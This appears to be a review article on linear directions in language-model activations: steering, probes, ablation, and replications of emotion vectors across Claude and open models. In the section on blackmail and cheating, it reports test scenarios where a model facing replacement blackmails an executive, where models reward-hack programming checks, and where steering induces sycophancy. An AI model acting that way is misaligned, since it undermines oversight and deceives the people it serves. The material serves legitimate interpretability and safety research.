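# Linear Representations of Complex Behaviours in Neural Networks: How Well They Hold Across Models and Scales, and Why They Arise

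## What it means for a behaviour to be a direction

An artificial neural network has a linear representation of a property when that property corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal values. A language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Researchers have found that many complex behaviours of these models correspond to single directions in that space, including refusing a request, writing in an angry or calm tone, answering dishonestly, and giving harmful advice across unrelated subjects. They can often tell that a behaviour is present or about to occur by measuring how far the numbers extend along its direction, and they can often produce or stop the behaviour by pushing the numbers along that direction while the model runs.

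It isn't obvious that a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions should matter so much to refusal, which involves recognising what someone wants, judging it and wording an answer. Nothing in the design of these networks forces them to work this way. How widely the finding holds across models and sizes, and why training should produce such directions, both depend on exactly what "a direction for refusal" means.

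### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). The list computed at one layer for one token is a vector called an activation. A vector of three numbers can be drawn as an arrow in space, and the same geometry of lengths and angles applies to vectors of several thousand numbers. A direction is where such an arrow points, regardless of its length.

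Almost all current language models are transformers, and a layer in a transformer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. If $x_0$ is the embedding and $o_k$ is the output of layer $k$, the residual stream after layer $l$ is

$$x_l = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_l.$$

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the stream's size as hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Inside each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, and a second component transforms each token's vector separately. Each head carries its information through a narrow channel, often of 64 or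 128 dimensions. Some experimenters record activations inside single heads instead of in the stream.

Elhage and colleagues infer from the additive design that information one layer adds persists until another layer cancels it, so the same direction can stay meaningful across a range of layers. They also infer that the stream has no privileged axes, because an engineer could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. A single coordinate of an activation therefore means nothing by itself, and the coordinates of a direction in one model can't be compared directly with those in another.

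### Finding a direction

The commonest recipe is difference in means. The experimenter collects one set of texts that show the behaviour and another set that resembles it in everything else, runs the model on both, and records the activations at a chosen layer. If $\bar a$ is the mean activation on the first set and $\bar b$ the mean on the second, then, in the notation of *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) with small changes,

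$$v = \bar a - \bar b, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $v$ is the difference vector, $\lVert v \rVert$ is its length, and $u$ is the unit vector (length 1) in the same direction. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that averaging over many samples removes variation unrelated to the behaviour. Differences in topic and wording, for example, mostly cancel. But any other systematic difference between the two sets remains in $v$. If the texts with the behaviour are all questions and the others are all commands, $v$ is partly a direction for questions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a finite dataset can also contaminate the estimate, even when the behaviour has its own direction.

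A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + c$ from an activation $h$ and outputs "yes" when the sum is above zero. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ to separate the examples as well as possible. Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first principal component accounts for the largest share of the variance, the second for the largest share of what remains, and so on. The method does not determine the sign of a component, so researchers have to decide which of its two opposite directions represents the behaviour.

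Researchers compare two directions within one model using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### Using a direction, with a worked example

Three operations recur in nearly every experiment. Projection measures how far an activation extends along the direction. Steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference vector while the model runs. Removal, which many papers call ablation, subtracts whatever component the activation has along the direction:

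$$p = u \cdot h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers. The mean activation is (5, 2, 2) on texts with the behaviour and (2, −2, 2) on texts without it. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the unit vector in that direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The mean with the behaviour projects to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 and the mean without it to −0.4, so the midpoint, 2.1, can serve as a threshold. A new activation of (5, 5, 1) projects to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is above the threshold, so it would be classified as showing the behaviour.

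| Operation on (5, 5, 1) | Calculation | Result | Projection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection only | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 1 | flagged, since 7 > 2.1 | 7 |
| Steering with α = −1 | (5, 5, 1) − (3, 4, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Removal | (5, 5, 1) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | 0 |
| Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 | (5, 5, 1) + (0, 0, 5) | (5, 5, 6) | 7 |

Steering and removal are different operations, not different strengths of the same one. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas removal shifts each one by whatever amount brings its projection to 0. A typical activation without the behaviour has a projection of −0.4, so removal pushes it slightly towards the behaviour.

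The bottom row of the table is a specificity control. If adding (0, 0, 5) in a real model changed the behaviour as much as adding (3, 4, 0), the experimenter could conclude only that adding a vector of that length disturbs the model, not that the chosen direction matters. Random vectors of equal length serve the same purpose.

Steering strengths are hard to compare across studies. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that one popular method, contrastive activation addition, equalises the lengths of its vectors across behaviours but not across layers, although activations grow longer with depth. Another method, activation addition, keeps whatever length the sampled activations give. A coefficient of 2 therefore changes the activations by a different amount in each method. Beyond some value of $\alpha$ the text becomes incoherent, so experimenters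 look for a range that changes the behaviour but keeps the text coherent.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear structure drew wide attention in 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues studied the word vectors of a recurrent language model. They found that the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman", so the same gender vector leads from the male word to the female one in both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe word vectors reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark in 2016. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a surge of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued the syntax, word meaning and sentence length that classifiers could extract from activations. In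 2022 a team at Anthropic popularised the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in machine learning. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. From 2023 on, other groups reported directions for sentiment, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal in models with billions of parameters. Lee and colleagues count 447 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from two in 2022.

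According to the hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in activation space, where a feature can be any property of the input or of the upcoming output. This does not specify how many features are represented this way. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority do. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative.

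One of Smith's reasons, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can act on knowledge without storing it as a separate item. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many small dispositions in its circuitry, with no component that represents the rule. A behaviour like refusal could have worked the same way, in which case there would be no direction to find. Finding a direction for such a behaviour is therefore informative, but only about that behaviour.

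Lee and colleagues are less happy with the weak form. It is nearly impossible to refute, they argue, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature wasn't one of the "some". They propose to state the hypothesis only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset: a feature $y$ is linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and constant $b$ exist for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(W h + b,\; y)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

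that is, if a linear readout of the activation $h$ predicts the feature with an average error below a tolerance set in advance. This is a stricter standard than most of the literature follows, and it has an awkward consequence. Physicists do not wake up to a new universe, whereas developers keep replacing the models that interpretability researchers study, and a result for last year's model does not automatically carry over to its successor.

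A separate ambiguity concerns the word "linear". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reduced it to two tenets. Under "Composition as Addition", the activation for several features at once is the sum of their separate vectors. Under "Intensity as Scaling", a stronger presence of a feature means the same vector made longer. If one feature at ordinary strength contributes (3, 4, 0), then at double strength it contributes (6, 8, 0), and together with a feature that contributes (0, 0, 2) it gives (3, 4, 2). In general

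$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m,$$

where $a_i$ is the vector for feature $i$ and $z_i$ its intensity. Any fixed offset is left out here.

Neither tenet requires a feature to be one-dimensional. Olah wrote the note partly in response to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which found features that need more than one dimension, such as a circle for the days of the week. He thought most interpretability work could accommodate such features with little change. A failure of addition or scaling would be far more damaging, because steering relies on an added vector leaving other features alone and on a larger coefficient giving more of the same effect. Some vectors in real models don't behave this way.

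### Reading a behaviour, changing it, and calling the direction "single"

"There is a direction for X" can mean that X can be read from a direction, that altering the direction changes X, or that no other direction does the same. Veitch observed in a 2023 talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that there is no obvious reason for parallel word differences, probes and steering vectors to coincide. Park and colleagues' formal definition unites them, but its guarantees cover only a model's last layer.

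The weakest of these claims is that a behaviour can be read from the activations. In the three-dimensional example, the first coordinate alone separates the two means (5 against 2), and so does the second (2 against −2). Any direction that is not perpendicular to the difference between the means, (3, 4, 0), separates them to some degree, and a space of thousands of dimensions contains many such directions. A working probe therefore shows that the activations contain information about the behaviour, but not that later layers use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the two as "formation" and "use".

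The best direction for reading a feature may also differ from the direction that stores it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call these the probe vector and the representation vector in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. In the small example, let the behaviour lie along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an unrelated feature along (0, 1, 0). An activation that contains only the unrelated feature, (0, 5, 0), projects to 4 on the behaviour's direction, which is a false positive. A probe with weights (5/3, 0, 0) instead returns the exact strength of the behaviour and gives zero for the unrelated feature. But a good detector can be a poor steering vector. This probe points 53 degrees away from the behaviour's direction, and steering with it would raise the behaviour while lowering the unrelated feature, because (1, 0, 0) equals 5/3 of the behaviour's direction minus 4/3 of the unrelated feature's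 direction.

In real models, a vector's accuracy at detecting a concept does not establish whether adding it will promote or suppress that concept. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for five concepts in single attention heads of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some vectors separated the examples very well, but adding them suppressed the concept and subtracting them promoted it, on average over many prompts. They then corrected the sign of such vectors in a standard steering method that picks the heads with the best detectors, and results improved in 27 of 30 experiments. These results are for individual heads, so directions in the residual stream may not behave this way.

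Steering experiments can show that a vector is sufficient for a behaviour, if adding it makes the behaviour appear, and that the model needed that component in that setting, if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Neither result rules out a different vector with the same effect. Yao and colleagues raise a similar concern about the best-known study of refusal, in which Arditi and colleagues added and removed one difference vector and took both successes as evidence for a single direction. They argue that this combined conclusion is stronger than either experiment supports, because addition depends on the vector's length and removal only on the line it lies along. Both experiments are still evidence that the direction affects refusal, but showing that it is the only such direction requires a separate search for alternatives.

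Changing one concept can also change others when a space holds more concepts than dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a minimal example with three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. They cannot all be perpendicular, so an intervention on one inevitably moves another. Language models have thousands of dimensions but are commonly thought to represent many more features than that, using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. Under superposition, experimenters should expect any intervention to have some side effects, and they have to measure how large those are.

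### Four grades of robustness

A report that a direction "holds across models" can mean any of four things, which differ a good deal in strength.

- A direction can be found in each model. The experimenter repeats the recipe from scratch, with the new model's own activations, and obtains a direction that detects or changes the behaviour on texts that played no part in the estimate. The last condition matters, because two sets of texts almost always have some difference in means.
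- The directions stand in the same relations to one another. If joy lies close to pride and far from fear in one model, it does so in the other.
- A direction can be mapped between models. The experimenter fits a transformation from one model's activations to the other's on shared texts, carries the direction across, and finds that it still works.
- Its effect passes specificity controls. Random or perpendicular vectors of equal length do much less, and unrelated abilities stay largely intact.

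Directions from two models usually can't be compared directly, so we compare the relations among them instead. The models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the axes don't correspond. Yao and colleagues point out that the comparison then has to use structures that shared inputs induce in both models, such as which items lie near each other. Some agreement of this kind is expected by chance. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular (with 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically around 0.016 in absolute value), so finding that anger and geography are nearly perpendicular in both models is weak evidence of shared structure. A shared pattern of clearly positive and negative similarities is better evidence.

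If the number of shared texts is no larger than the number of dimensions, a linear map can match almost any two sets of activations perfectly, including unrelated ones. Experimenters therefore need to test the map on new texts, preferably with a behaviour that was absent from the texts used to fit it.

The grades are not strictly ordered. Specificity can be tested within a single model, and a direction may pass that test even if every attempt to map it to another model fails. The choice of models to compare also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, and a tuned model is the same network after further training as an assistant. Because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights, their axes largely correspond, and their directions can be meaningfully compared directly by cosine similarity. For the same reason, agreement between them is weaker evidence of robustness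 than agreement between models that different companies trained separately, on different data and at different sizes.

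## Emotion concepts: found in Claude, then tested in open models

Emotions make a good first case because other researchers could closely follow a published method. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic described how to extract emotion vectors from the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reported that steering with some of these vectors changed how often Claude resorted to blackmail or cheated on programming tasks. Within six months, others had applied the method to models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the later studies tested only whether the vectors stand in the same relations to one another in other models.

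### From stories to vectors

The team started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each word on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. Each story was about a character who feels the emotion. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey desperation, for example, through what the character does, says and physically feels. Every topic appears under every emotion, so differences in subject matter should largely cancel in the averages.

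The researchers then ran the model on the stories and averaged the residual stream over each story from its 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the mean over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j} \bar h_j.$$

The last step applies the removal operation to the emotion vectors, taking out the top principal components of activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to explain half the variance in those activations. This removes much of the variation unrelated to emotion. The main findings also hold without this step.

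The baseline in the formula is the average emotion, not neutral text, so the 171 vectors add up to zero. In any model, every emotion must therefore have a negative cosine similarity with at least one other. The specific negative pairs are informative, however. In Claude, joy and sadness are one such pair, while fear lies close to anxiety and sadness close to grief.

Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In one check that the vectors respond to meaning, a user says they took either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, feel great and want more. The two prompts differ by a single digit, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector is considerably more active at the dangerous dose.

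The team also ran a principal component analysis on the 171 vectors. The first component explains 26 or 27% of their variance (the paper's figures differ) and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a 1977 study, it correlates at r = 0.81 with that study's human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The second component explains about 14% and correlates at 0.66 with arousal, the intensity that separates outrage from gloom. Valence and arousal are the two main dimensions in much of the psychology of emotion, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the match especially surprising, since they expected that a simple text-embedding model might produce something similar.

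A single emotion can also have more than one direction. When the researchers extracted vectors from dialogues, the vector for the current speaker's anger was nearly perpendicular to the vector for the other person's anger, and it made little difference which of the two was the AI assistant. The vectors also track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no vector that tracks a lasting mood. "The anger direction" therefore refers to the current speaker's anger at that moment.

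### Steering preferences, blackmail and cheating

The first causal test concerned preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities, asked Claude to choose between the two in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the kind used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (r = −0.74).

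They then steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, if two activities were evenly matched, one would win about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and about 15% after losing 303. Across the 35 emotions tested, the correlation between an emotion's activation and preference predicted how far steering with it would shift preference (r = 0.85). Detection and control therefore agreed here, though they did not in the attention-head experiments of Torop and colleagues.

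In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant called Alex. Alex learns from company emails that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The team used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the situation as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. The programming test uses tasks whose checks no honest solution can pass, so the model must either admit failure or pass the checks with a trick, which researchers call reward hacking. In one task, the model has to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast, and the trick is a formula that works only for lists with a regular pattern, like those in the checks.

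| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Raising the steering strength on the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the overall rate of cheating across seven programming tasks from about 5% to about 70%. But when the model was steered towards desperation, its transcripts often showed no sign of emotion.

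A strength of 0.05 means that the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation, so the vectors added for different emotions at the same strength are equally long. Comparing emotions therefore partly tests whether the effect is specific to desperation, and the results are fairly convincing. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so neither the size of the added vector nor unpleasantness in general explains the effect of desperation. But stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the behaviour. With the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at +0.025 and then declined, because at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it to bargain.

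A different group of emotions affected sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should not. Unsteered, Sonnet 4.5 rarely showed egregious sycophancy in these tests. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased it, while steering away from them reduced it but made the model harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, while the model steered towards "loving" praised their "profound gift". These vectors evidently control the model's general manner towards people, and sycophancy and harshness change with it.

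### Valence replicates, arousal less clearly

Anthropic did not release its stories or code, so others had to recreate them to repeat the work. In June 2026, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues did this for two open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* Each model wrote its own set of stories, and the researchers ran both sets through both models. The sets had only 9 stories per emotion, compared with Anthropic's 1,200. Even so, the first principal component correlated with human valence ratings at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to Claude's 0.81.

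The correlation peaks late in Apertus and early in Gemma. In Apertus it is near zero through the first half of the network and passes 0.60 only at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma it peaks at layer 16 of 42 on the Gemma stories and then fades, and on the Apertus stories it is close to zero by layer 18. A researcher who looked only at layer 28 of Gemma, the two-thirds depth used for Claude, could easily have reported that valence failed to replicate. The overall arrangement of emotions in Gemma changes little between layers, so the later layers probably still contain the valence information, though it is no longer the largest source of variation.

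The second component's correlation with arousal ratings depended on which model wrote the stories. It reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with Gemma's stories, but no more than 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories may vary more in intensity, in which case the difference would come from the texts rather than from the models reading them.

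In September, Hollowell (2026) published a much closer replication, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Hollowell kept every choice that Anthropic had disclosed, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories, and ran them through the base model Gemma 2 27B. At layer 31 of 46, the first component explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated with valence at 0.72. The second explained 13.4% and correlated with arousal at 0.67, almost the same correlation as in Claude.

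Hollowell nevertheless did not count arousal as replicated, because each axis had to hold up across different sets of emotions and different layers. Valence met this requirement, but arousal moved off the second component when the analysis used only the 45 emotions with human ratings, and its correlation with that component kept changing sign before layer 27. Arousal's dependence on the choice of emotions also explains an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues, who had found no single arousal component in three other models using 27 emotions. When Hollowell repeated the Gemma analysis with random sets of 27, arousal moved off the second component in about two-thirds of them.

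Claude wrote all the stories, so the geometry might have reflected Claude's fiction more than Gemma. One of Hollowell's checks used ordinary documents from public collections. In those documents, emotions whose vectors point in similar directions also tended to be active on the same words, with a correlation of 0.907 over all pairs, although the test covered only the documents that activated the vectors most strongly. The vectors were poor at pinpointing emotion within a text. The strongest token for an emotion was a number, a punctuation mark, a function word or a space in 52.6% of cases, and the rate for random directions was only somewhat higher, at 66%, so a monitor built on these vectors would have to average over whole passages.

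### Six Gemma models and a preregistered comparison

Testing one base model can't show the effects of size or assistant training. In October, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended the same procedure to Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a tuned version. Hollowell preregistered the study, recording before collecting data for the comparison which quantities to compare, the expected direction of each change, and for most of them a floor, the smallest change that would count. The floor was 0.15 for correlations with human ratings. For shares of variance it was one percentage point, because Anthropic's own figures disagree with one another by that much. A change below the floor counts as null even when statistically significant. Hollowell set some details of the tests after extraction but before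 grading any result.

| Model | First component's share | Second component's share | Valence r | Arousal r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.62% | 12.75% | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| 2B tuned | 31.89% | 12.66% | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9B base | 29.85% | 13.93% | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 9B tuned | 29.16% | 13.57% | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27B base | 26.73% | 13.38% | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 27B tuned | 27.27% | 12.85% | 0.772 | 0.578 |
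| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 27% | about 14% | 0.81 | 0.66 |

All six models have both axes, but arousal is weaker and more variable. Their tables of pairwise similarities between emotions are also nearly identical, with agreement above 0.99 in each of Hollowell's nine comparisons.

The most striking test asks whether one model's vectors predict another's. The models have different numbers of dimensions (2,304 at the smallest size and 4,608 at the largest), so Hollowell fitted a map that may rotate or reflect the whole set of vectors and rescale it by one common factor, but may not stretch it in any particular direction:

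$$\min_{s,\,R}\ \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{fitted}} \lVert s R\, v_e - w_e \rVert^2,$$

where $v_e$ and $w_e$ are the vectors for emotion $e$ in the two models, $R$ is the rotation and $s$ the scale. Each fit used four-fifths of the emotions and then predicted the rest. The score is the rank of the correct emotion when all 171 target vectors are ordered by closeness to the prediction, so guessing would give a median of about 86. The median was 1 for every pair of models. In one direction for each of the fifteen pairs, that is 2,565 predictions, a single emotion failed to land nearest its own vector.

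This result is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it looks, because both models were given the same stories, and quirks of the 1,200 stories about being "scared" could help a map distinguish that emotion from "frightened". When Hollowell gave the two models stories on different topics, the median rank stayed at 1. But comparing plain word counts, without a language model or a map, also ranked the right emotion first about 88% of the time on that split. The test therefore can't distinguish a shared concept of each emotion from a shared record of the words that go with it.

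Size had a clear effect, and in the opposite direction to the prediction. Hollowell had expected the first component to carry more of the variance in larger models, but its share fell from 31.6 to 26.7% in the base models and from 31.9 to 27.3% in the tuned ones. Its correlation with valence barely moved. The participation ratio gives another view of the same change. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, the ratio is

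$$\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals 1 when one component has all the variance and $k$ when $k$ components share it equally. It rose from 6.90 to 8.39 in the base models. Larger models thus spread emotions over more directions, although a simple classifier could tell the 171 emotions apart about equally well at every size. Parameter count may not be the cause, because Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model and the 27B model from scratch.

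The arousal result shows how much a comparison between model sizes can depend on the choice of layer. The correlation for arousal rose by 0.168 between the 2B and 27B base models, which is above the floor, though the registered significance test did not pass. That figure uses layer 17 of the 2B model, because two-thirds of the way through its 26 layers is 17.33. With layer 18 instead, the rise shrinks to 0.012.

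Hollowell had predicted that tuning would strengthen both axes. On average, it raised the valence correlation by 0.056 but lowered the arousal correlation by 0.083, and both changes were well under the floor. The second component's share of variance fell at every size, by an average of 0.32 points, which is statistically clear but also below the floor. One measure, the stability of the geometry across later layers, did exceed its floor, but only because of the last layer of the 27B base model. Tuning moved some emotions more than others, and "regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" were among the most displaced at every size. Hollowell acknowledges that the floor for correlations was stricter than it needed to be, so these results show that tuning has little effect on the geometry, but not that it has none.

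Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic applied one set of vectors to both the base and tuned versions of Claude and measured how active each emotion was just before the assistant replied. After tuning, "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active, and "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" were less active. They assumed that the vectors kept their meaning through tuning. Hollowell's results make that assumption more plausible, at least for Gemma. Training an assistant seems to change which emotions are active much more than it changes the directions that represent them.

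### Much of the geometry precedes the first layer

A model's embedding table holds a starting vector for each token, and the vector for "trembling" is the same whether the next word is "hands" or "leaves". In both studies, Hollowell built a second set of emotion vectors from this table alone by averaging the starting vectors of the tokens in each story and then following the usual steps. This did not require running the model, so these vectors cannot reflect how it processes a sentence.

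The embedding tables still had much of the same structure. The first component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51 in all six models, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 at the main layer. In the 27B base model's table, "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. Maps between the models' embedding tables placed every held-out emotion at rank 1 for all thirty ordered pairs of models. So the near-perfect mapping at the later layer did not require any computation by the layers.

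The table contained very little information about arousal, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.18, none of them significant. The layers must therefore build most of the arousal axis, which may be why it varies so much with the depth, the stories and the set of emotions. In the 2B and 9B models, the valence correlation appeared only after components found in neutral text were removed, and it was below 0.08 without that step.

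Separately trained networks may therefore arrange emotions alike because they have learned the same facts about which words occur together, rather than because they have arrived at the same internal model of emotional life. There are good theoretical reasons to expect word statistics to produce such patterns. The vectors are still useful despite the baseline, since the correlation with valence rises by 0.21 to 0.29 between the table and the main layer. But similar geometry is weak evidence that the models use the vectors in similar ways when they write.

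### The same model can disagree with itself

The Gemma 2 models share a developer, a vocabulary and training data. The broadest comparison across developers is *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), which covers 21 emotions in twelve models from six families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong computed a table of distances between all pairs of emotions for each model, then correlated the tables. Tables from five of the six families correlated at 0.74 to 0.92, and within each of those five, the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.92 or more. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B behave in opposite ways on compliance tests, yet their tables correlate at 0.81.

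The exception was the base version of Gemma 3 1B, whose agreement with every other model was only about 0.20. Nearly all of its activations point in the same direction, with an average cosine similarity close to 1. Jeong considers comparisons by cosine similarity unreliable in such a model.

All of those figures come from one procedure applied identically to every model. When Jeong kept the model fixed and changed the procedure, the agreement fell sharply. Emotion vectors obtained by having the model read a passage correlated with those obtained by having it write one at 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.091 in Mistral 7B. Among vectors from writing alone, changing settings such as the number of samples, the token position and the layer reduced the agreement to between 0.02 and 0.03. Storing the model's numbers with 8 bits instead of 16 reduced it to 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama.

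Two models can agree at 0.8 when the same method is used on both, but results from a single model hardly agree when the method changes. A failed replication of an emotion vector may mean only that the replication used a different token. This is the best argument for copying every disclosed choice, as Hollowell did, but the same result is also a reason not to read too much into his success. If the geometry appears only under a particular method, it may be partly a product of that method.

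### Causal tests in open models, and a direction for pain

Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues steered a model, so their work does not show whether emotion vectors in open models affect behaviour. Two other studies provide some evidence that they affect output. Before the Claude study, Zou and colleagues steered models with emotion directions and changed how often they refused requests. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), steering Qwen towards an emotion also activated Chinese tokens with a matching meaning. Neither of these experiments repeated the blackmail or programming tests, so the evidence above for those effects comes only from Claude.

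In *The Pain Axis*, the widest steering test with a similar method, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 short sentences, half about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain and half about related things that aren't pain, such as fear, anger or a weighted blanket. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two halves, with the main components of the control sentences removed.

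The direction separated pain from the controls in every model. On held-out natural-language sentences, the AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence projects further along the direction than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance.) Models with 2 billion parameters did about as well as those with 72 billion, and base models did about as well as tuned ones.

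It is less clear whether the direction is specific to pain. Its cosine similarity averaged 0.12 with a fear direction and 0.21 with a negative emotion direction. But the controls that Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted included sentences about fear and anger, which in itself makes the pain direction less similar to those emotions. When they built every direction against neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 for fear and 0.77 for negative emotion.

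Here too, word statistics can produce part of the result. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied the same method to static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, and separated pain sentences from everyday ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88. Injuries described as painless also scored well below painful ones, as they do in the language models. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that separation alone proves little, but point to a result that static embeddings did not reproduce. In all 25 models, the pain direction was more active when a user insulted or gaslighted the model than when a user described their own suffering. The gap averaged 1.03 standard deviations across the models, compared with −0.44 to 0.30 in four sets of static embeddings.

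Steering also worked in all 25 models. The models completed 50 bland prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, that all ended in "I feel:". As the steering strength increased, the completions went from vague discomfort to declarations of worthlessness and failure, and finally to repetition or nonsense. They hardly mentioned bodily pain. A follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), found the same thing with specificity controls. At the three doses tested, 3, 9 and 10 of 10 completions contained words such as "ashamed" or "stupid", whereas a fear vector and a random vector of equal length produced at most one such completion. None of the 160 completions in the follow-up experiment mentioned physical pain. The direction has a real and fairly specific effect, but "self-reproach" might describe it better than "pain".

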